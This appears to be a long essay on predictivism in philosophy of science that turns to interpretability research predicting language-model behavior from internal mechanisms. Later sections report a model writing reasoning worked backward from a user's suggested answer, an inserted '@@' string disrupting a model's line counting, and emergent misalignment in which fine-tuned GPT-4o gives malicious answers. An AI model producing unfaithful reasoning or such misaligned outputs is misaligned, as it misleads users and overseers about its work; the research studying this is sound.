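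Strong predictivism has few defenders. Dellsén objects that the usual theories of justification base support on perception or on coherence among beliefs, and neither depends on how somebody thought of a theory. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, points out that strong predictivism conflicts with the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. If predicted results count for more, a theorist could strengthen her case by staying ignorant of them while she works. Collins (1994), in *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, also rejects the strong view. But he concedes that learning that a theory predicted its data "can give us an additional reason for believing it is true", because it may be evidence about the theory's structure. Since the late 1980s, much of the literature has focused on identifying what prediction is a sign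 of.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

One possible reason is that a successful prediction may indicate a reliable method. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin and records the results, which look random. Asked for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, this person reads back the 99 results and adds that the last toss will be heads. A second person writes down all 100 outcomes before the first toss. Her first 99 are correct, and she also predicted heads for the last toss.

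Both people make the same claim, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But those Maher consulted put the probability of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second. They reasoned that the first person was probably guessing about that toss, and that the second must have some way of foreseeing tosses.

Bayes' theorem makes this reasoning exact. Let R be the hypothesis that the second person has a method that never fails, and suppose that otherwise she is guessing. A guesser calls 99 tosses correctly with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰. After 99 correct calls, then,

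P(R | 99 correct) = P(R) / [P(R) + (1/2)⁹⁹ × (1 − P(R))].

This is close to 1 as long as

P(R) ≫ (1/2)⁹⁹ × (1 − P(R)),

which means that an observer was far more likely to come across someone with a working method than someone who guessed right 99 times in a row. That condition is easy to meet. An observer who at first gave the method one chance in a trillion should think it about as likely as not after 40 correct calls. After 99, the odds in its favor should be about 600 quadrillion to one.

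The first person's 99 results leave P(R) where it was, because anyone can read back a list. In a simpler version of the calculation, which Howson published with Allan Franklin, the probability of heads on the last toss is then

P(R) + 1/2 × (1 − P(R)),

which is barely more than 1/2. Maher treated methods as either perfect or random to keep the mathematics short, and he later showed that the result also holds for methods of intermediate reliability.

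The calculation assumes that nobody singled out the second person because of her success. Howson imagines so many computers, each printing a different sequence, that one is certain to match all 99 tosses, although none can foresee them. Similarly, if an organizer hands each of 1,024 people a different sequence of ten tosses, exactly one of them will get all ten right, and her eleventh call will be no more reliable than anyone else's. Syrjänen thinks science is somewhat like this, because many theorists compete over long periods and some will make striking predictions whether or not their theories are true. How much this matters depends on the number of attempts and on how specific the prediction was. A few dozen guessers could easily include one who calls five tosses correctly, but no realistic number could include one who calls all 99.

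Marc Lange questioned the coin example differently, by changing the sequence. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. One person watches them and then predicts that the pattern will continue on the last toss. The other wrote down the whole alternating sequence in advance. They now seem about equally likely to be right about the last toss, although only the second person predicted the first 99.

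Lange's explanation uses Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a statement whose parts are so unrelated that confirming one gives no reason to believe another. "Lead is heavy and Lima is in Peru" is an example. A random-looking list of tosses seems to be another, so 99 correct entries copied from the record give us no reason to believe the hundredth. But if somebody predicted those entries, we begin to suspect that they are connected in some way we have not noticed. When the tosses alternate between heads and tails, both people can already see the connection, so the successful prediction adds no further support.

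Lange thinks scientists who fit theories to known facts tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. For example, when experiments failed to detect motion through the ether, Hendrik Lorentz added to his electrodynamics the claim that moving bodies contract. Evidence for the electrodynamics did not support the contraction claim, or vice versa, and Lange thinks this is essentially why Einstein dismissed the contraction as ad hoc.

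Lange's example counts against global predictivism, the view that prediction always helps, but Maher never claimed that. His proof assumes that a person without a reliable method could be wrong about the last toss, and the advantage he derives for prediction shrinks as that error becomes less likely. In Lange's example the tosses alternate, so even someone with no special method can continue the pattern and will very probably be right.

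### Fudged and overfitted theories

Peter Lipton looked instead at what can go wrong when people fit a theory to facts they already have, as did Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober in joint work. Lipton's concern was that a theorist may fudge her theory to fit a known result, which she cannot do if she doesn't yet know the result. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. The proposal fitted the new fact but clashed with the general belief that no substance has negative weight, and with the fact that many things get lighter when they burn.

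But other chemists could see what was wrong with negative weight without knowing when it was proposed. Lipton answered that scientists are imperfect judges of how coherent a theory is, and that a theorist who fudges may sincerely find the fudge natural. If others know that the theorist already knew the result, they therefore have reason to suspect a fudge they haven't spotted. This answer works best for outsiders and for theories too intricate to inspect.

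Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, are concerned with a more measurable fault. Real measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every data point has fitted the errors as well as the pattern, and it will tend to predict new points badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a type of curve will predict:

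score = log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k.

Here M is a type of curve, L(M) is the curve of that type that best fits the data, and k is the number of adjustable quantities. A straight line has two, and a ninth-degree polynomial has ten. If the best line gives a log probability of −20 and the best polynomial gives −14, the polynomial fits better. But subtracting k gives the line a score of −22 and the polynomial −24, so the line should do better on new data.

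Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of a data set and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator waits for all the data and builds a theory to fit. If they arrive at the same theory, it makes no difference which of them predicted anything. If their theories differ but an observer can calculate both scores, the observer can judge the theories by those scores alone. Knowing who made predictions helps when the observer knows neither the theories nor how they were built. In that case, Annie may have overfitted, but Penny probably did not, because a curve fitted to the errors in the first part of the data would probably have missed the second part. Predictivism therefore holds in some of their cases and fails in others, and they take no position on which are more common in science.

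Hitchcock and Sober give an example of harmless accommodation. Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimeters, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide. Douglas and Magnus object that the width of a desk is a fact taken from a measurement, not a theory. They argue that overfitting can spoil the step from data to a pattern, but that avoiding it does not show which of several theories correctly explains the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober think the idea of overfitting applies to theories too. They compare the claim that the Sun is at the center, or that the Earth is, to a type of curve whose details astronomers can adjust. But it is hard to see how anyone would count the adjustable parts of a whole theory of astronomy.

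### White's archer

A common argument for predictivism is that if a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, her work explains the fit, and if she did not, only the truth of the theory could explain it. Collins and others found a mistake in this argument. If a theory entails a fact, it does so as a matter of logic, so neither the theorist's work nor the state of the world is needed to explain the fit. But we do need to explain how the theorist came to choose a theory that entails the fact.

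Roger White compares the theorist to an archer aiming at the truth. If her theory entails an observed fact that she didn't design it to entail, that is evidence of good aim, meaning that her way of arriving at theories has a good chance of producing true ones. If she designed the theory to entail the fact, it would have done so however bad her aim was.

White presents his account as a strong form of predictivism. He argues that even someone with all the evidence and background knowledge of the time would not know exactly how reliable the theorist's instruments and habits of reasoning were, so a successful prediction would still be informative. Dellsén nevertheless lists White among the weak predictivists. That seems right, because in White's account a successful prediction matters only as evidence of the theorist's reliability, and anyone who already knew how reliable the theorist was would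 not need it. The account also gives no reason to think that fitted theories are false, since a theory can be true even if its author made it fit the facts.

### Theories with adjustable parts

To explain the advantage of prediction, John Worrall distinguishes a theory's core idea from the quantities it leaves open, such as the wavelength of sodium light in the wave theory. In his view, if physicists calculate that wavelength from the bands that the light makes behind two slits, the bands support the completed theory, with the wavelength filled in, only for someone who has other grounds for thinking that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional support. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports both the completed theory and its core without that condition.

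Worrall worries that evidence could never favor one core idea over another if adjusting a theory to fit the evidence counted as much as predicting it. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes his complaint that one can work any core idea into a system with the right consequences. Ptolemy's followers did this with the idea that the Earth is at the center. To account for the planets sometimes appearing to move backward across the sky, they added smaller circles called epicycles and adjusted them until the motion came out right. If the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, the backward motion follows without such adjustments, because the planets periodically pass one another. On Worrall's account, the Copernican theory therefore predicted the backward motion, even though astronomers had known about it since antiquity.

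Howson analyzed the same sort of case with probabilities. Suppose a rigid theory entails a result *e* without any adjustment, and a flexible theory has one open quantity that *e* will fix. Each theory has a probability of 0.1 beforehand, and *e* has a probability of 0.2 whether or not the flexible theory is true. The version of the flexible theory that fits *e* then starts at 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, since it is only one of the versions that might be correct. When *e* occurs, Bayes' theorem divides the probability of anything that entails *e* by 0.2:

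rigid theory: 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

fitted version of the flexible theory: 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1

The result raised the probability of the rigid theory and its rival by the same factor, so the rigid theory is still five times as probable as its rival. This is close to Keynes's diagnosis that people mistake a difference in prior support for a virtue of prediction. The probability of the flexible theory with its quantity left open stays at 0.1, which agrees with Worrall's claim that fitted evidence does not support a theory's core.

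Whether the rigid theory received more support depends on how one measures support. Dividing each theory's final probability by its starting probability gives the same result for both. Howson instead subtracts the starting probability from the final one, which gives 0.4 for the rigid theory and 0.08 for the fitted version. He therefore accepts that a predicting theory receives extra support if the two theories start out equally probable. But a low starting probability can outweigh that extra support. If the rigid theory had started at 0.01, it would have risen only to 0.05, leaving it less probable than its fitted rival.

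In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) argues that timing has no scientific significance in Maher's account either, and that Maher's view is best read as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own. Worrall's view also has a difficulty, because someone must decide which consequences follow naturally from a theory's core. A follower of Ptolemy, for example, might have argued that adding more circles was natural in an astronomy based on circles.

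### Mendeleev and the historians

The most detailed historical dispute concerns Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. His 1871 table arranged 62 elements by atomic weight so that similar properties recurred at intervals. Mendeleev claimed that undiscovered elements belonged in the gaps in this pattern, and he described three of them in detail. Chemists were skeptical until one of them found gallium, which matched the first description. Another found scandium, which matched the second. The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before the third element, germanium, was discovered in 1886.

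Maher points out that chemists became much more confident in Mendeleev's prediction of a third element after the first two he predicted were discovered, although the table had grown only from 62 known elements to 64. Fitting two more known elements into the table would hardly have changed anyone's mind, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions did. Chemists had previously had little respect for Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented a pattern in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Maher thinks the successful predictions showed that the method was reliable.

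Howson and Franklin deny that Mendeleev's case resembles the coin tosses. The hypothesis that a person can foresee tosses does not entail how any particular toss will land, so reading back a list of results doesn't test it. Mendeleev's theory does entail the properties of gallium, regardless of when gallium was discovered. Since there was no alternative explanation of those properties, they would have supported the theory strongly whether they were discovered before or after it. The philosopher Robert Hudson objected that Howson and Franklin's own formulas favor prediction. Howson answered that Hudson had made an elementary mistake in holding that a hypothesis could make the evidence more likely and yet gain no support when the evidence came in. Howson was right about the mistake, but his reading of the case requires the periodic law of 1871 to have been definite enough to entail gallium's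 properties without much help from Mendeleev's judgment.

The historian Stephen Brush studied how scientists received new theories. He found that in several episodes they gave no special weight to results discovered after the theory. These episodes included the bending of starlight by the Sun, Hannes Alfvén's theories of plasma in space, and the revival of big bang cosmology. He thought Mendeleev's predictions were an exception and had helped persuade chemists. Eric Scerri and Worrall disputed this, and Brush and others replied.

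The records may not settle the question. Douglas and Magnus observe that many famous theories both made striking predictions and explained familiar facts elegantly, so it is hard to know which impressed people. Brush's findings also concern whether the theory or the result came first, so they leave open whether scientists care, or should care, that a theorist used a result to build the theory.

### The case for fitting

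Two recent works go further and question whether prediction has any overall advantage. Syrjänen agrees that fudging and overfitting are dangers, but argues that prediction has its own problems and that a theorist can often offset its advantages by fitting more data. He concludes that novel prediction offers "at best, modest advantages" in very limited circumstances. He would rather judge a theory by how its content relates to the evidence, such as how specific and wide-ranging its consequences are.

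Dellsén argues that fitted evidence has an advantage too, because the data are less likely to be falsified or biased. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to invent it or to drop the measurements that disagree, and she may see what she hopes to see. If she forms her hypothesis only after collecting the data, she can fit the hypothesis to the data instead. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance implied a ratio of 3 to 1 for certain traits in his peas, and in one case he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher later concluded that somebody, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data to match what Mendel expected. Dellsén also cites an analysis of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 percent said they knew of colleagues who had.

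The effect on the hypothesis follows from a rule for learning from uncertain data, due to Richard Jeffrey:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose a hypothesis H has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If a reader is 98 percent sure of the data because the scientist had no hypothesis to protect, the probability of H is 0.79. If she is only 90 percent sure because the scientist had staked a reputation on the result, the probability is 0.75.

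The difference is small in this example, and it disappears if the reader collected the data herself. The argument also assumes that a scientist with no definite hypothesis has nothing to gain from a particular result, which is not always true. One of Dellsén's own examples is Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking the MMR vaccine to autism. Wakefield had ties to companies that stood to benefit from doubts about the vaccine, and almost any hypothesis that made the vaccine look dangerous would have helped them.

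### When a prediction adds nothing

Most participants in the debate can accept weak predictivism. White remarked that it "is not controversial", and David Harker, who thinks philosophers should leave predictivism behind, grants that some weak versions may be correct. The participants disagree more about how much evidence a successful prediction gives someone who can examine the theory and its origins directly.

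In Maher's example, the 99 successful predictions are informative only to an observer who is unsure how the second person made them. An observer who knows that she controls the coin with a hidden magnet will expect all 99 to be right, and will trust the hundredth for the same reason. An observer who knows that she copied her list from a table of random numbers will attribute the 99 successes to luck and give the last prediction a probability of 1/2. Similarly, someone who can calculate the Akaike scores doesn't need Penny's record to find out whether she overfitted, and a chemist who can see that negative weight is a fudge doesn't need to know its history.

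Douglas and Magnus argue that theories are rarely worked out in full and that nobody can see all of their consequences, so indirect signs of a theory's quality remain useful. They also think prediction can indicate different things at different stages of research, a view they call pluralist instrumental predictivism. An observer who has ruled out overfitting may still want to know whether the theorist's method is reliable, and a successful prediction can help them judge that. Testing a prediction also usually produces a new measurement, which is useful however much one already knows about the theory.

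The usual preference for prediction can reverse when an observer already knows how reliable a theorist's method is, because she then learns nothing more about it from a successful prediction. If she is still unsure whether the theorist reported the data honestly, then by Dellsén's reasoning she should have more confidence in a hypothesis built to fit those data than in one that predicted them.

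## Predictions from internal circuits to new inputs

Before large language models became common, researchers used findings about the internals of image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, to predict their mistakes. In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Activation Atlases*, a method for mapping the features that a classifier uses for each category. The map for "wok" contained noodles, which suggested that the classifier distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food in them. When the researchers pasted noodles onto a picture of a frying pan, the classifier labeled it a wok. In 2021, OpenAI researchers studied CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and found neurons that responded to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. This implied that a written word might outweigh the rest of a picture. When the researchers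 stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Both predictions were about how an unaltered model would respond to a new picture, unlike steering results such as the swap of Texas for California. Researchers have since made similar predictions about language models, but how much of the result they worked out beforehand varies widely.

### Reasoning backward from a hint

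Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. In the attribution graph for this step, features for the user's 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to promote 0.8. The team concluded that the model had worked backward from the user's answer, since 4 / 5 = 0.8.

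If that is right, when a user suggests the answer *h*, the model should write a "cosine" of *h*/5 (0.6 for a hint of 3, for example) and a final answer of *h*. The team varied the suggested answer, and the model consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the user's suggestion.

For comparison, they used a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. In the graph for that problem, the answer came from the square root of 64 and did not depend on the hint, so changing the hint should have made no difference. The model always got the correct answer, though it did some second-guessing along the way. This control strengthens the result because a model that simply tended to agree with users should have followed the hint on both problems.

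The behavior was only moderately novel. Researchers already knew that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer, and Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess about what they would find in these prompts. Someone who had not looked inside the model might also have predicted that it would follow a hint on a problem it cannot solve and ignore one on a problem it can. The intermediate value is more specific to the graph, because a model that made up a cosine and then copied the hint at the end would give the same final answer, but its cosine would not be *h*/5.

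The graph also does not show why the model used the hint, because the method does not trace how attention patterns form. The graph therefore gives no general rule for which other problems will lead the model to reason backward.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. In the attribution graph, features for unfamiliar names and features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant both promoted a group of "can't answer" features. Declining therefore seemed to be the default, and the team inferred that features for familiar people and topics must suppress this default when the model does answer.

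They tested this by putting Michael Jordan's name in the same question. If they were right, the "can't answer" features would be weaker, and features for known entities would be suppressing them. Both were true, but these were predictions about internals, since nobody doubted that the model would answer "Basketball".

When the team then activated the known-entity features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply. Other results went against the account. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and interesting effects generally required steering features far beyond their original levels. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that they had found only part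 of the mechanism.

They next applied the account to a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it said it could not name one with confidence. The account suggests that Karpathy's name is familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model cannot recall what he wrote. Several known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were indeed weakly active for Karpathy, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the team substantially suppressed these features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became stronger and the model eventually declined to answer.

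The team already knew about the false attribution when it looked for a cause, so its account explains that mistake but did not predict it. The account did predict the internal state behind the mistake and the effect of steering. To predict behavior, the team could have ranked new names by how strongly they activate the known-entity features, then forecast how often the model would invent a paper for each person. A tester without access to the internals might guess that the model invents papers more often for famous names, but probably could not produce the same ranking.

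The same study also predicted that a change in wording would delay a refusal, based on an account of how the model comes to refuse harmful requests. The change had some of the expected effect.

### Addition outside arithmetic problems

While studying how a model adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Many of the texts on which this feature was active had no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Others were academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, the model has to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995.

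The team noticed that the feature was active in citations and then worked out why, rather than predicting it from the feature's label and then checking. The arithmetic reading of the citations is still convincing because it explains in detail why a feature found in a sum should be active there.

A later step tested whether the feature contributes the last digit of the year. If it does, replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 should change that digit from 5 to 8. The team made the replacement, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Like the Sacramento swap, this was a test on an altered model.

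In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked more deliberately from one kind of addition to another. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They proposed that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggested that the model might instead move six places around it. But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find that circle for the answer at the point where the model combines the two inputs.

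If the model's activations contain 14 at this point, as proposed, copying the relevant part of them into an ordinary addition problem should make the model answer "14". If the model instead moves around a circle of months, there is no reason to expect that answer. After this intervention, the model gave the predicted sum, or the predicted sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same correct month but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" to a question about months, should produce "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, the corresponding success rate was at least 40 percent.

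Feucht and colleagues located the relevant part of the activations by training a search to produce the expected answers within each task, so the training partly explains the success within a task. They did not train the search to transfer sums between tasks, which makes those results a better test. Copying that part from "six months after August" raised the probability of 14 and, unexpectedly, of 114. They suggested afterwards that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it reasons about months.

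The account also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On months questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model must predict where the line breaks go, although it receives each token only as an identifying number, which doesn't indicate the token's length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the last one has reached 42 characters with the words "also called".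 The word "tin" would fit, because a space and three letters bring the line to 46. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so a line break has to come first. In the version where the next word is "aluminum", the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

The model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, and the length of the next word. The team started with attribution graphs, which contained features for all three, and then examined how the model computes them.

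Attention heads do the counting. An attention head is a component that, at each token, copies information from earlier tokens, and its attention is the weight it gives to each of them. A counting head uses the last line break as its starting point. For the first *s* tokens of a line, it attends only to the line break. Tokens average about four characters, so its output then stands for roughly

*s* × 4 characters.

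Farther along the line, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*. Once no attention reaches the line break, the current token must be at least *s* + *r* tokens into the line, and the output stands for roughly

(*s* + *r*) × 4 characters.

The head also adjusts its estimate if the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average. For example, a head with *s* = 5 and *r* = 10 would contribute an estimate near 20 early in the line and near 60 later. Each head is imprecise, but the heads have different values of *s* and *r*, so the sum of their outputs is much more accurate. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

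The model represents counts from 1 to 150 as positions along a twisting curve, rather than as one number that grows. The average activations follow this curve, which lies almost entirely in six dimensions, and each of ten features covers one stretch of it. At the line breaks, the model stores a similar curve that represents line width.

Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width. In effect, they rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single boundary head may be unable to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together. After finding one boundary head, the team correctly predicted that there had to be others. Features late in the model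 compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word, and promote a line break if the word won't fit.

Steering experiments supported this account. When the team removed the dimensions that hold the count, the model's loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. When they substituted the average activations for a different count, this changed whether the model broke the line.

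### Disrupting the count with "@@"

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". This string marks off a header, so it can make sense to start counting from there.

This suggested that "@@" would interfere with the count in ordinary prose if it attracted these heads there too. If the model restarts its count at "@@", it should underestimate the length of the line and continue when it ought to break. The team inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

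The team inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions to test whether almost any nonsense in the middle of a sentence would have this effect. Half of the strings repeated one character, as "@@" does. Most strings changed the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. Repeating a character made no clear difference. The team lists seven strings that had a large effect, including "@@", ">>" and "}}", and most of these looked like code or separators.

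The team also measured how much each string drew the counting heads' attention away from its usual target. The more a string diverted their attention, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a line break. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the "@@" result alone, because the account implies a relationship across all the strings. However, the researchers had not singled out ">>" or "}}" in advance.

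In a further experiment, researchers asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two lines. Inserting "@@" into one line distorted the comparison, regardless of the order of the choices. But when the text after "@@" was longer than the entire other line, the model picked the other line as shorter. This is expected if the model measures length from "@@", and general confusion would not explain it.

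The disruption was unlikely on most other views of the model. If only the seven listed strings had a large effect, a string chosen at random would have had about a 1 in 26 chance of being one of them. Someone who suspected that code symbols cause trouble would have had better odds. The researchers had already seen the heads attend to "@@" in git diffs, but they had not used the model's behavior on prose containing "@@", so the result was use-novel. The prediction was also about the unaltered model, which makes it one of the best examples in this literature.

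The prediction did not include how far the probability should fall, and another explanation fits some of the results. The code symbol might lead the model to treat the passage as code, where lines end for other reasons, and might also happen to attract the counting heads. This explanation fits the comparison of two lines less easily. Researchers could test it more directly by leaving "@@" in the passage and preventing only the counting heads from attending to it. If the line break became likely again, the heads would be responsible for the drop in probability.

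### The counting mechanism in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on its internals and have instead looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. The most direct attempt, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), covers several model families. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. Gemma-2-9B did so 77.9 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 62.5 percent. Larger models did not always do better. Pythia-410m scored 63.8 percent, while the larger GPT-2-XL scored 19.7 percent.

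Models that did well generally had a clear internal count. A simple probe explained 87 percent of the variation in position in Gemma-2-9B, 85 percent in Qwen3-8B and 79 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 36 percent in GPT-2. In the better models, the average activations again followed a smooth, twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues found an accurate count after the first two layers of Claude, but in T-Tech's tests the best layer was never that early, and in one model it was the eighteenth. T-Tech describes its probe results as correlational and did not try "@@", so its work is evidence that other models have a similar representation, but it does not retest the prediction.

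Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the count in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's line breaks missed the correct position by 13.5 characters on average. When the researchers removed the three dimensions that held most of the curve, the error rose sharply, but removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then tested whether a cleaner curve would make the model more accurate. They trained the model to bring its internal count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a model trained on correct line breaks.

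Another experiment complicates this apparent success. Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up helix from the improved model into the original. This should have removed much of the error if the messy helix had been the cause, but the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. They found the same pattern with months. Training the model toward cleaner number representations raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, while copying those representations into the original model raised it only to 37.3 percent. The helix is involved in counting, but the training evidently changed something else that mattered, since repairing the helix alone was not enough to correct the behavior.

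The comparison heads may work beyond the task in which researchers found them. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer became more active as the end of the sentence approached. To see whether the same heads work when the prompt never mentions a length, the researchers then gave the model two random strings of equal length followed by a third. They guessed that the model stores the length at the mark that closes each string.

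To test this, they took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had seen the shorter strings. In these heads, the curves for length and position lined up as they do in Claude's boundary heads. Dunefsky and colleagues also used the heads' output to search ordinary text for other uses, and found them in tables made of text characters and in tweets embedded in news articles. Like the citations, these uses were discovered rather than predicted, but they suggest where to look for new predictions, such as whether a string that disturbs the count in one of these settings also disturbs it in the others.

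### Predicting right answers and errors

Single cases cannot show how often such predictions succeed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) ran a more systematic test on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier work had at least partly identified a mechanism for each task. The researchers changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the correct answer, such as adding typing errors or translating names, and tried to predict from the mechanism whether the model would still answer correctly.

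The researchers' most successful method checks whether the mechanism still works on a new question. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two others. The researchers take the part of the new question's activations that should hold an intermediate result and insert it into questions the model has already answered correctly. If the intermediate result is sound, the model should give the answers that the mechanism implies. The more often it does, the higher the estimated probability that the model will answer the new question correctly.

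Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the changed inputs, this method was the best in 8 of 10 settings. In a task where the model had to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, the method scored 0.997 after the researchers changed the language of the names, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it gave its answer. The advantage depended on how well researchers understood the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test whose questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format, the method scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence.

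The researchers judged the answers against known solutions, so the outcomes did not depend on the internal finding. But the method needs the model's activations on every new question, so it is closer to reading the model's internal state than to forecasting from the mechanism alone. It supports the general claim that the same mechanism produces correct answers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It does not predict what the model will answer when the mechanism fails.

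Circuits have done badly at predicting a model's errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four small circuits that researchers had identified in GPT-2 small. The circuits seem to perform a long-studied task in which the model should continue a sentence such as "Ana and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with "Ana". Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the model's activity replaced by averages, and compared its choices with those of the full model. The circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the full model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors.

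High overall agreement can hide this problem because errors are rare. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. A rule that always gave the correct name would have agreed with the model more than 99 percent of the time without describing any mechanism. Errors also tend to be close calls, which a slightly inaccurate circuit could easily mispredict. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. This shrank several of the gaps on science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit they tested on the names task.

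They then searched the attention heads left out of the best-known circuit and added those that helped it reproduce the model's errors. On the 26,000 prompts, which they had kept out of the search, the original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of the errors and the enlarged one 75.1 percent. The added heads lowered the circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. They improved the circuit more than random heads did, and more than a simple bias toward the wrong name could explain.

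The names task is much simpler than most of what people use language models for. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Even on the names task, the established circuit predicted the model's mistakes poorly until researchers used other mistakes to revise it.

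## Predictions from persona features to misaligned behavior

Predicting whether a model will behave harmfully in untested situations is much more useful to developers than predicting a wrong name in a simple task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports that models trained this way sometimes fantasize about world domination or choose Hitler as their ideal dinner guest. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrowly bad examples.

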